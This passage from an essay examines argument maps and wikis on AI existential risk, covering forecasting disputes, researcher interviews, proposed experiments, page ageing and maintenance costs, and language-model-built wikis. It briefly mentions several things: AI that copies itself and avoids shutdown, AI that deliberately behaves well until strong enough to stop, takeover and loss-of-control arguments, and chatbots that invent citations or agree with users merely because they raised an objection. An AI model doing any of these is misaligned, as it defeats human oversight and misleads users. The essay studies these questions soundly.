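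The two groups had also rediscovered an old dispute. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. One worried participant answered that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Soares had made the same objection to Carlsmith's six premises. Knowing both arguments evidently doesn't settle which one fits the facts.

Nor did the groups disagree much about how capable AI will become by 2100. They differed much more about what will follow and how soon:

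| Question | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
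| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force that shapes the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The severe harms in the fourth row include extinction, the loss of half the population and a large fall in human well-being. The worried group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole thousand years. An argument map with a single box labelled "AI will be catastrophic" would hide how close the two groups are on the longer question. Adding a date to the box would show that they differ mainly on the risk before 2100.

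The cruxes that could be settled by 2030 explained little of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks part of the rest comes from differences in worldview that aren't specific to AI. Sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents, after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

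That last difference is a serious problem for argument maps. A sceptic of this kind might go through a map of Carlsmith's case, find no step that looks wrong, and still hardly change her estimate, because in her experience long chains of plausible steps often lead to false predictions. An editor can record this as an undercutting objection to the whole argument, but better replies to objections about individual premises won't answer it. Evidence might, since the sceptics said they would become more worried if evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. An editor who wants to reach them should therefore link each premise to relevant experiments and incidents as well as to other arguments.

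For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. If researchers reason this way, a wiki that persuades a few trusted researchers could also influence many people who never read it. A study that surveyed only the wiki's readers would miss this effect.

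Views on AI risk may not be unusually hard to change. In other fields, scholars with conflicting theories sometimes design and run a study together, called an adversarial collaboration. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 people who had taken part in 13 of these projects. The participants rarely abandoned their original theory, though many came away with a more nuanced view of the problem. One said that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". These scholars might be expected to change their minds more often than people who only exchange arguments, because they had new data to discuss and nearly all their projects had ended in publication.

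### Interviews and follow-up emails

Gates's 97 interviews, nearly all with machine-learning researchers, had more encouraging results. Five to six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work.

According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, 82 of the 86 people Gates contacted for the follow-up replied. If the percentages refer to those 82, about 42 people reported a lasting effect and 12 reported a new action. Even if everyone else among the original 97 would have answered no, the share reporting a lasting effect would still be 43%.

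The meaning of the answers is less clear. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that researchers were asked two yes-or-no questions, "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" and whether it had caused any new actions at work. Someone could say yes after becoming more worried, after concluding that the arguments were weaker than expected, or after simply learning that the field of alignment existed. The last may have been fairly common, since 76% had heard of AI safety in the interviews but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

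It is also much easier to report a lasting effect than to revise a forecast. Many participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate might have said yes to Gates's first question because they had spent weeks learning how the other side thought, even though their estimates of the risk of catastrophe hardly moved. Gates's interviewees may also have said yes partly out of politeness, since Gates had talked to them one-on-one and then emailed them to ask whether the conversation had mattered.

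Gates asked 58 researchers on the spot whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. If the other 39 had all been asked and said no, the share would have been 25% instead of 41%.

The transcripts contain better evidence about one belief. At some point in their interviews, 30 people said that AI with roughly human-level general abilities would never be built. Nine of them also estimated when it might be. In the four transcripts that the analysts checked, the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests that these people had reconsidered. Four of the nine thought it would take more than 200 years and only two thought it could happen within 50, so most still didn't expect it soon.

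Researchers who accepted the argument about alignment or the one about instrumental incentives were quite likely to expect human-level AI eventually, but many who expected it still rejected the arguments. A map that begins with how AI systems acquire goals may therefore lose readers who think human-level AI will never exist. These readers first need a page that addresses that doubt, though a good answer won't necessarily persuade them of the rest of the case.

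Gates could respond to what each interviewee said, which a fixed text cannot do. A researcher who thought that testing would catch every dangerous system could hear a reply to that objection without reading replies to twenty others. A well-organised wiki could imitate this by letting people start from their own objection. But the interviews tested a conversation with an attentive person, and nobody knows how much of the effect a web page would reproduce. The interviews also had no comparison group of researchers who had an equally long conversation about something else.

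### What researchers like to read

A wiki can't change researchers' views if they dislike it and stop reading it. In a pilot study, Gates and Burns asked roughly 28 machine-learning researchers to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports how the researchers rated each one, from 1 to 7, on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

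The researchers preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers. Their favourite was the opening of *More is Different for AI* by Jacob Steinhardt. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard with modern methods and a talk by Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI did worst overall. Gates and Burns thought both were excellent, and said that people in effective altruism generally liked them. Several researchers complained about philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence instead of speculation. These complaints resemble the sceptical forecasters' distrust of theory and the comments in Field's survey.

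The pilot can't show that researchers dislike arguments divided into premises, although Carlsmith, who is known for them, came last. His talk differed from Steinhardt's posts in subject, format and the author's profession, and the researchers knew who had written what. They went through the material in a set order, so some may have judged Carlsmith's talk by comparison with Steinhardt's posts, which came just before it. Small differences in the ranking also mean little. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for how much people liked them, and the next best, a talk by Gates, averaged 5.4. A commenter calculated that a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

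A more basic problem is that Gates and Burns didn't measure whether anyone's views changed. Another commenter pointed out that some of the best-liked pieces made milder claims about existential risk, while Cotra and Carlsmith argued for it most directly. A researcher may like a text because she already agrees with most of it. A third commenter objected to the apparent assumption that the arguments were correct and only needed better presentation, and asked why knowledgeable researchers rejected them. That question is more useful for a wiki, because editors can add the answers to the page as objections.

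Judging by the pilot, a page for machine-learning researchers should probably begin with a technical problem or an experiment and link from there to the philosophical argument. Of the 55 researchers who discussed with Gates whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 said they would first need to learn more, have a more specific research question, or have some incentive. A page that ends with a well-defined open problem would give them somewhere to start, even if it didn't change their estimate of the risk.

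### Changing papers without changing conclusions

The best evidence that a reference work can influence researchers is a randomised experiment by Thompson and Hanley, in which new Wikipedia articles on chemistry changed the wording of later chemistry papers. None of the studies on AI risk offers evidence as strong, but the experiment did not measure whether scientists changed their minds about a disputed question.

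Researchers change their wording much more easily than their conclusions. A chemist who looks up a reaction might borrow a phrase, adopt a standard name or follow a link to a paper she hadn't seen, all without giving up a belief. Her view on a controversial question may depend on years of her own experiments and on what her colleagues think, and one page adds little to that.

The same could happen in alignment. Suppose a researcher agrees with LeCun that sensible engineers would build in safeguards. While writing a paper, he looks up instrumental convergence on a wiki. He now uses the correct term, cites the original argument and answers the best reply to his own objection. His paper is better and easier for his opponents to respond to, but his estimate of the risk hasn't changed. Although the wiki didn't persuade him, it kept him from repeating old moves, as Yoshimi hoped debate maps would.

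A reference that many researchers consult can also spread errors about what experts know, even if it never persuades any of those researchers that AI is dangerous. For example, if a popular wiki reported that only 21% of AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, authors could copy the figure into their introductions without opening Field's survey.

### Two experiments worth running

The most direct test would randomly assign machine-learning researchers to three groups. One would use an argument wiki for 40 minutes. Another would spend the same time on an ordinary article with the same arguments, objections and replies, and the third would read about an AI topic unrelated to risk. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the wiki's format helps, and the third would show how much answers change without any relevant reading.

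Before reading, participants would rate each premise, estimate the overall risk and write down their main objection. Afterwards they would answer the same questions, restate the argument and give what they thought was the best reply to their objection. Someone with no connection to the wiki should repeat the survey six months later, so that participants have less reason to be polite. The follow-up should ask which beliefs changed and in which direction, which Gates's yes-or-no questions couldn't show.

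To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 between any two groups, the experimenters would need about 200 people in each group, or 600 in total, if answers before and after the reading had a correlation of about 0.7. If researchers responded and dropped out at the same rates as in Field's survey, the experimenters would have to invite about 7,500, and more to allow for people who don't answer after six months. AI Impacts invited far more researchers than that to its survey, but forty minutes of reading is a bigger request, so the experimenters would probably have to pay participants.

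A second experiment could randomise pages instead of people and measure what researchers write. Editors would list 60 objections that recur in papers and forum posts, prepare a page with the best replies to each, and publish 30 of the pages, chosen at random. A year or two later, judges who didn't know which pages had been published would look for all 60 objections in new papers and posts, and count how often each appeared without mention of a well-known reply. If this happened less often for the 30 objections with published pages, the wiki would have improved the debate, even if researchers' P(doom) hadn't changed.

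The editors would have to leave the other 30 pages unpublished for the whole period, which they might find hard to justify if they thought the pages were useful. They could promise to publish them at the end, though some of the replies would probably need updating by then.

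## How quickly do these resources go out of date, and what keeps them current?

Replies on an alignment wiki can go out of date before anyone has measured whether they helped. A page goes out of date when new evidence supersedes it, when the people it cites change their minds, or when its terms fall out of use.

Old terms are the easiest to fix. Arbital had a page on "context disaster", the danger that an AI system that behaves well in one setting, such as training, will behave badly in another, such as after release, when it is much more capable. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* notes that people would now call this "misgeneralization". The page may still be correct, but somebody who searches for the new word won't find it. An editor can solve this in minutes by adding the new name and a redirect. Replacing the old term throughout is riskier because it could change the meaning. "Context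 disaster" also covers a system that deliberately behaves well until it is strong enough to stop, whereas "misgeneralization" usually suggests that training taught the wrong lesson by accident.

People's views are harder to keep up with. Ajeya Cotra, one of the supporters AI Impacts names, guessed in January 2026 that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Seven weeks later, a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt had moved the other way the previous summer. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, but that progress had turned out only somewhat faster than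 before.

Several people became more alarmed in late 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, expected the "intelligence explosion" in 2027 "after all", with AI rapidly speeding up AI research, and that some former sceptics had partly changed their minds. The most influential new evidence was a report on research at the AI company Anthropic, but Anthropic had redacted the most important data.

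All these changes concern how fast AI will improve. Someone who now expects powerful AI sooner may not have changed their mind about whether its goals will be bad. An editor should therefore date each person's view and attach it to a particular premise.

### An objection that evidence overtook

In 2023 a critic could reasonably object that AI systems can't carry out long tasks alone, and so couldn't follow a plan to gain power. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since measured how long a task they can complete. It times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system is predicted to complete half the time. AI agents are usually several times faster than people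 on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works alone for 16 hours.

In January, METR (2026) put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. That is at least 270 times as long, so the objection in its original form is out of date.

The factor of 270 is rough. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were expected to take people at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The early gains were also easier than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks which take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going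 from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) was unsure how much some alternative models would change its results, but thought the new results were relatively unlikely to fall outside the existing margins of error. Even with these uncertainties, an objection that assumes AI can only do tasks of a few minutes is out of date.

It is still reasonable to make the narrower objection that METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs don't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working on their own, completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data like these to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. Hong's *How good are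 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

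An editor could therefore replace the old objection with something like "As of November 2026, AI agents often fail at work that takes a person several hours and requires judgement." OpenAI's estimates for March were only 23% and 13%, so the new objection may not last long either and should keep its date.

The evidence is also relevant to only part of the argument from competent non-aligned agents. It supports the first half of premise 3, that the systems will be highly competent, at least in software. It slightly supports premise 1, because an agent has to keep working towards a goal over many steps, though a system that finishes the task it was given doesn't necessarily have goals of its own. It isn't relevant to premise 2, that humans won't know how to give AI good goals, because a system could complete month-long tasks and have excellent goals. A long horizon also doesn't show that competence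 brings power, the second half of premise 3, and the corporations objection is as strong as it was in 2023.

### How fast medical reviews age

The best measurements of ageing come from systematic reviews in medicine, which collect the studies on a question and assess them together. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published from 1995 to 2005 and looked for the first signal that each needed updating. These signals included a main result gaining or losing statistical significance, an effect changing in size by at least half, new information about harm, and caveats that would affect doctors' decisions.

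The median time to a signal was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6), but 23% of the reviews had one within two years, 15% within one year, and 7% by the time they were published. Publishing delays help explain the 7%. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found a median of eight months between the last literature search and publication.

Reviews of cardiovascular treatments went out of date 2.7 times as fast as other reviews, and reviews whose original studies disagreed went out of date about twice as fast as those whose studies agreed. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that the median review stays current for just under three years in fields that publish a lot. AI research also moves quickly, and its sources disagree.

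A signal for updating doesn't mean the conclusion was wrong. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 medical reviews that Cochrane, an international organisation, published in 2010. By June 2017, 293 had been updated. Of these, 204 pooled the results on a main outcome, and the conclusion changed in only 8. The two studies are consistent if most new evidence makes a conclusion more precise or adds a warning, though they covered different reviews and counted different things.

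### Measuring the rate for alignment

No known study gives a similar figure for pages on alignment, partly because it is harder to say what counts as important new evidence. An appendix to Shojania (2007) lists the criteria used for the medical reviews. A trial counted as "pivotal", for instance, if it had at least three times as many participants as the largest earlier one or appeared in one of five leading medical journals. In alignment, the best reply to an argument may be a forum comment, which has no sample size to compare.

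The date of a page's last edit doesn't reliably show whether the page is current. AI Impacts last changed its list of eleven arguments in June 2024, and the page still carries a warning that it may be "incoherent or inaccurate". A page that nobody has edited for two years may still be accurate, or it may have been abandoned. Even twenty recent edits may only have corrected punctuation.

Page histories could still help measure how quickly pages go out of date. LessWrong's histories cover lenses and summaries as well as the main text. A researcher could pick 100 pages at random and take the version of each from the same day in 2024. Judges who knew the field but hadn't written the pages would then look for the first later event that made an important statement false or misleading. They would need a list in advance of the kinds of events that count, such as a measurement that contradicts a premise,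 a named supporter withdrawing support, or a standard term acquiring a new meaning. Pages with no such event would count as still current on the last day of the study, which is how survival analysis treats patients who are still alive.

The judges should include both sceptics and people worried about AI, because each might miss evidence against their own side. Shojania and colleagues had no judges who specialised in the medical topics, and listed this as a limitation. The researcher should also report the three kinds of ageing separately. If most pages failed because of old vocabulary, they would be easy to fix.

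Between 4 April 2025 and 8 May 2026, the record for METR's highest published time horizon passed to a new model at least seven times, according to METR's change log, so a sentence naming the record-holder stayed accurate for about eight weeks on average. Editors can avoid much of this updating by linking to METR for the current record and writing down only what it implies for the argument.

### What maintenance costs

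Suppose a wiki has 300 pages, about as many as AISafety.info, and half of them would be out of date after a year if nobody revised them. If pages go out of date at a constant rate *r*, the share still current after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, so *r* is ln 2, or about 0.69 per year. Editors who fix each page as soon as it goes out of date would make 300 × 0.69, or about 208, revisions a year. This is more than 150 because some revised pages go out of date again within the same year. At four hours per revision, the work would take about 830 hours a year, or two fifths of a full-time job.

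The constant-rate assumption fits the medical reviews fairly well. With a median of 5.5 years, it implies that 22% will need updating within two years and 12% within one. Shojania and colleagues found 23% and 15%.

The total depends heavily on the median life, which nobody knows for alignment:

| Median life of a page | Revisions a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 416 | 1,660 |
| 1 year | 208 | 830 |
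| 3 years | 69 | 280 |
| 5.5 years | 38 | 150 |

If the median page goes out of date in one year and editors can revise only 100 pages a year, the wiki will settle at about 144 current pages and 156 out-of-date ones, because at that point pages go out of date as fast as editors can repair them. Readers would have no way of telling which pages were current.

At the $2,500 a month that AISafety.info offered its fellows in 2023, 830 hours of revision would cost about $12,000. This seems affordable even for a project short of writers, but it leaves out the work of finding the pages that need revision. If an editor spent 20 minutes checking each page every month, the checks would take 1,200 hours a year, more than the revisions. With a median page life of one year, about 17 checks in 18 would find nothing to revise. A good maintenance system therefore has to identify the pages likely to need revision.

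### Triggers and deadlines

A living review is updated on a set schedule or whenever relevant new evidence appears. A schedule alone seems to waste effort, because 111 of the 204 Cochrane updates added no new trials to the pooled results on a main outcome. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* similarly suggests that updating every two years, which is Cochrane's policy, may be too often for some reviews and not often enough for others. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* (Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for deciding which reviews need updating and applies it to 24 reviews.

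An alignment wiki could do this by listing a few triggers for each premise. The editor of premise 3 might review it when METR publishes a time horizon of more than a month, or when evaluators find that an AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The second trigger is one of the Forecasting Research Institute's best cruxes. An advantage of reusing such cruxes is that people on both sides have already said the answer would matter to them.

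Triggers reduce routine checking, but somebody still has to watch for the events, and an editor can't set a trigger for evidence that nobody expects. Updating a review can also take as much effort as writing the first version, according to *Systematic online living evidence summaries*. For one review of animal studies of nerve pain, researchers repeated the search after three years and found 11,000 new publications to screen. No study has tested whether triggers keep pages on alignment current.

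The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relies on named authors instead. Each author agrees to keep an entry up to date and gets a deadline for the next revision, usually several years away. Subject editors review the changes, and the encyclopedia archives an edition every quarter so that scholars can cite a text that won't change. Authors get credit, which many wikis don't give them, and an author who changes her mind can revise her own entry. This model needs a permanent editorial staff and a great deal of work by academics whose employers value the publication. The encyclopedia has lasted since the 1990s, which is good evidence that the model can survive, but most writers on alignment don't have a university that rewards them for maintaining an entry.

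Deadlines also need somebody to enforce them. *The global stock of research evidence relevant to health systems policymaking* found that only 30% of 501 Cochrane reviews in one database were up to date within the two years Cochrane recommended.

Long revision deadlines suit subjects that change slowly. If pages go out of date at a constant rate *r* and are revised every *T* years, a page is current for an average of (1 − *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>) ÷ *rT* of the time. A page with a median life of one year is out of date about two thirds of the time if it is revised every four years, and 28% of the time if it is revised yearly. With the medical median of 5.5 years, a page revised every four years would be out of date only about 21% of the time. An entry on whether intelligence and goals are independent could probably go several years without revision, but one on what AI agents can do could not.

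### New editions and snapshots

The International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on general-purpose AI chaired by Yoshua Bengio, supplements its full editions with shorter updates. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two "Key Updates", published in October and November 2025, covered subjects that had changed too much to wait for the second edition, without revising the whole report. But the old edition stays as it was, so a reader who finds only that one can miss the corrections, and nobody seems to have measured whether readers of the main report find the updates. The report also depends on government support and over a hundred experts, which a volunteer wiki couldn't copy.

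Other reviewers start again each year. A pseudonymous writer called Larks published an annual review of alignment research from 2016 to 2021, and a group that includes Gavin Leech has published a "shallow review" of the field late each year since 2023. A new review doesn't contain old paragraphs that everyone has forgotten to update, and its date is obvious. Readers can also compare one year's review with the next to see which research programmes have disappeared. But the reviewers have to check even the parts that haven't changed, and a critic whose objection was recorded last year may have to raise it again. A yearly review can also depend on one person's willingness to write another, as Larks's did.

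The easiest remedy is a dated snapshot, like the blog copy of AI Impacts' ten arguments. The date shows readers how old the text is, if they see it, but doesn't keep the text current. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found that 90% of 300 reviews gave the date of their literature search in the full text, but only 47% gave it in the abstract, where most people would look first. A date inside a claim helps too. One premise on AI Impacts' older list is that developers don't understand the mechanisms of "AI systems developed in 2024". That won't become false, but a reader in 2026 can see that it may not apply to newer systems.

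A wiki could sensibly combine these methods, using triggers for premises that depend on measurements and named authors for philosophical ones, with a visible date on both. A yearly search for new names and for statements by listed supporters would catch much of what those methods miss.

### Tracking what depends on what

When an editor corrects a claim, other pages may still rely on the old version. Dependency tracking is a way to find them. Each claim gets its own record, and each page lists the claims that its argument uses. When somebody changes a claim, the software flags every page that relies on it, and an editor has to decide whether each page's conclusion still follows.

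METR's measurements are evidence about the claim that AI can't complete long tasks without help. They bear most directly on three arguments in AI Impacts' June 2024 list. The first is the argument from competent malign agents, later renamed the argument from competent non-aligned agents. The second is that humans will lose control by leaving decisions to more competent machines, which assumes that AI systems will ultimately be much more competent than people. The third is that AI will help lone actors with catastrophic projects, because large projects will need very little human labour. An editor who updated only the first argument would leave the other two with old evidence. With dependency tracking, changing the claim once would flag all three.

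METR's own page seems to contain a mistake that this could have caught. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model hadn't changed. An answer further down the page still gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes, almost exactly the old estimate, even though the people who produced the new estimate also maintain the page.

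Prose wikis rarely track dependencies because an ordinary link doesn't show why it is there. A page may link to METR because its conclusion depends on METR's measurements, or only to explain who METR is. Two pages may make the same claim in different words without linking to anything. Somebody therefore has to mark each dependency by hand and update the marks when the text changes. Wikis already struggle to get people to do this kind of uncredited work. Arbital recorded relationships between pages, but on LessWrong these are read-only, as are Arbital's requisites.

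Argument maps are easier to keep current because their arrows show which conclusions use which premises. In a map built with the Argument Interchange Format, two arguments can share a statement, so an editor has to change it only once. But a map doesn't show premises that its author left out, and when METR publishes a new measurement, the map is out of date until somebody enters it.

Flags can also become so numerous that editors ignore them. Suppose each of the 208 yearly revisions affects a claim used by five other pages. That would produce 1,040 flags, or about 170 hours of work at ten minutes each, which is far less than the 1,200 hours of monthly checks. But if each flagged page automatically flagged five more, one revision could send editors to 30 pages after two steps and 155 after three, more than half the wiki. The software should therefore pass a flag on only when an editor confirms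 that the flagged page's own conclusion has changed. In the METR example, an editor would check the page on lone actors, update its evidence about how much labour AI can replace, and probably find that the conclusion is still only that the risk goes up. Editors would then not need to check the pages that rely on that conclusion.

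## Can language models build and maintain them?

An editor who checked 300 pages every month would need about 1,200 hours a year. A language model could read them all in an afternoon, but it is less clear that it would identify the right things. Models could take over four jobs on a map or wiki: finding the passage that answers a question, extracting claims and objections from text, writing pages, and identifying outdated pages. A model can do one of these jobs well and another badly, and most tests of these jobs used subjects other than alignment.

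### Finding the passage

The chatbot on AISafety.info does the first job. It uses retrieval-augmented generation: a language model searches a set of documents and answers from the passages it finds. It was built partly because people kept repeating old objections. *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), a set of planning slides, quotes a $5,000 bounty for a chatbot capable of "speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo", meaning the mistaken ideas newcomers tend to bring up.

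The method has five steps:

1. Developers collect the documents. According to *AI Safety Chatbot*, the developers' announcement, their public dataset contains books, papers and blog posts on alignment, and a program regularly fetches new articles from selected sources.
2. A program cuts each document into short chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
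3. The user's question becomes a vector too. If it is a follow-up such as "What about companies?", a language model first rewrites it as a question that makes sense alone.
4. The program looks for the chunks closest to the question. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, *q* · *d* ÷ (|*q*| |*d*|), which is 1 when they point the same way.
5. A language model receives the best chunks and writes a summary, which the site shows with links to the sources.

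This makes material easier to find. Someone who wonders why engineers wouldn't simply add safeguards can type that question and reach a passage on instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

But the search finds passages on the right subject, and those may not settle the question. Arbital's answer to the corporations objection opens with a concession that corporations outperform individuals at some work, so a chunk containing only that paragraph would make Arbital seem to support the objection. Forum posts have also needed a minimum karma score to be included in the dataset, so the chatbot can't find an objection that the community voted down.

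AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* warns that the chatbot will sometimes make things up and advises readers to check its sources. *Chatbot with Your Data*, a developer's progress report from July 2023, listed "more thorough benchmarked testing" as still to be done. No accuracy figures for the chatbot seem to have appeared since.

The best evidence for the method comes from OpenScholar, a larger system that searches 45 million open-access papers. In *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (2026), Asai and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented 78 to 90% of its citations when it had no search system, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. They tested scientific questions, where a paper often contains the answer. But on a disputed question about AI risk, a system can cite every passage correctly and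 still leave out the best reply.

### Extracting claims and attacks

Researchers call the second job argument mining. A program finds the sentences that contain claims, then labels each pair of claims as supporting, attacking or unrelated. An editor or another program then merges duplicates and places the results on a map.

Language models have become much better at the pairwise step. *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) tested two families of open models by giving them a few labelled examples and asking them to classify new pairs as support or attack. Across ten datasets, the models did significantly better than the best earlier method, which used a smaller model trained for the task. Current models are far stronger and would probably score higher.

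A whole document is harder than a list of pairs, because most of its claims have no direct relation to one another. Suppose a long post contains 30 claims. They form 870 ordered pairs, of which perhaps 40 are directly related. A model that finds 90% of the related pairs and wrongly links 5% of the others would draw 36 correct arrows and about 42 false ones. An editor would have to check every arrow, which may still be quicker than starting from nothing.

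Two labels are also too few for an alignment map. "Attack" covers both objections to a premise and undercutting objections, such as the corporations objection, so the editor would still have to work out where each belongs. Premises that the author never wrote down are even harder to map, because there is no sentence to extract.

### Answers that a user can challenge

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman et al., 2025) describes a system in which the model writes the arguments itself. The model writes one reason for a claim and one against it, and can then do the same for each of those reasons. It also gives each argument a starting score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula, rather than the model, then calculates the claim's strength from these scores and from which arguments support or oppose which. The system accepts the claim if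 the result is above 0.5.

One of the formulas they use calculates an argument's final strength from its starting score *v*, the strength *s* of its support and the strength *a* of the attacks on it. If support is stronger, the final strength is *v* + (1 − *v*)(*s* − *a*). Otherwise it is *v* − *v*(*a* − *s*).

Take the claim that competent AI agents will end up controlling most of the future, with a starting score of 0.5. The supporting reason, that training tends to produce unintended goals, gets 0.6, and the corporations objection gets 0.7. Arbital's reply attacks the objection. All these scores are invented:

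| Starting score of Arbital's reply | Strength of the objection | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No reply on the graph | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.485 |

A weak reply here weakens the objection only a little, whereas in Dung's framework any unanswered reply would defeat it completely. A sceptic who thinks 0.8 is too generous can lower it and see how the result changes. The verdict doesn't flip until the score falls to nearly 0.1. Challenging an ordinary chatbot is less informative, because its explanation may not be how it reached the answer, and it may agree with an objection merely because the user raised it.

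Freedman and colleagues tested their system on claims already known to be true or false. It was roughly as accurate as the same models answering directly or reasoning step by step, so its advantage is that users can inspect and change the argument graph. Nobody can test a model's accuracy this way on whether AI will take over, because the answer isn't known. The model also sets the starting scores, so the graph shows the model's judgements but doesn't ensure that they are right.

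### Writing a whole wiki

Models can also write the pages, and this has become common for private use. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recommended the practice in April 2026, according to Newton's *An LLM wiki changed how I work*. The user puts source documents in a folder, and a language model organises their contents into a wiki, which it updates as new documents arrive.

*The case for an online encyclopedia managed by AI agents* proposes doing this for the public. Many people ask the same questions, so it is more efficient for an expensive model to answer each one once, on a page everyone can read, than for a cheaper model to answer it in thousands of private chats. A shared page also helps debate because critics can see what everyone else is reading and object to it.

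The Longterm Wiki is the closest thing to such an encyclopedia for AI safety. It comes from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that Ozzie Gooen founded to build software for researchers. Anthropic's model Claude writes all the text. In February 2026 the wiki's home page, *AI Safety Knowledge Base*, gave the total as 641 pages, though its page about itself gave about 550.

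A basic page costs roughly $3 to $6 to generate and a better one $10 to $30. Five AISafety.info fellows would have cost $37,500 for three months, which would pay for more than 6,000 basic pages. Arbital failed because it had trouble finding writers, but that is no longer the main difficulty.

Longterm Wiki's *System Architecture* lists the steps for making a page. A search service finds web sources for about ten cents, and other software downloads them. A language model then writes the page, and the next step checks its quotations against the downloaded text to catch invented ones. The software repeatedly fixes any faults it detects, and finally the page gets a grade.

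The wiki also has pages that resemble an argument map. Their index, *Key Debates in AI Safety*, lists seven "crux" pages on questions such as whether AI poses an existential risk and whether governments should pause its development. Each is meant to give the main claim, the strongest arguments for and against it, and a tentative verdict with a level of confidence. Four "formal arguments" set out explicit premises, with evidence and objections for each step. One makes the case for existential risk, one makes the case against it, and two address whether alignment is hard or easy. The index invites readers to send in new arguments, rebuttals and complaints about mischaracterised views.

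The layout is good and the invitation asks for the right things, but the ratings are more doubtful. An argument gets three dots for "strong" if it is "widely accepted, hard to refute", which are two different qualities. Instrumental convergence is widely accepted on LessWrong, and LeCun rejects its relevance, but neither fact shows how hard it is to refute. Another weakness is that a model wrote the case against existential risk to represent the sceptics. Swoboda and colleagues at least asked other academics to correct their versions of sceptical arguments.

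### How the wiki scores itself

The Longterm Wiki gives its pages many scores. In February 2026, the data behind its page *Stampy / AISafety.info* included ratings of 5 for novelty, 5 for rigor, 4 for actionability and 6 for completeness. The page's quality score was 45, but a separate field suggested 87. The page, which had eleven tables and no footnotes, also had 13 points for structure, based on features such as tables, sections and links. If the maximum is 15, that is 87%, so the suggested score probably reflects formatting.

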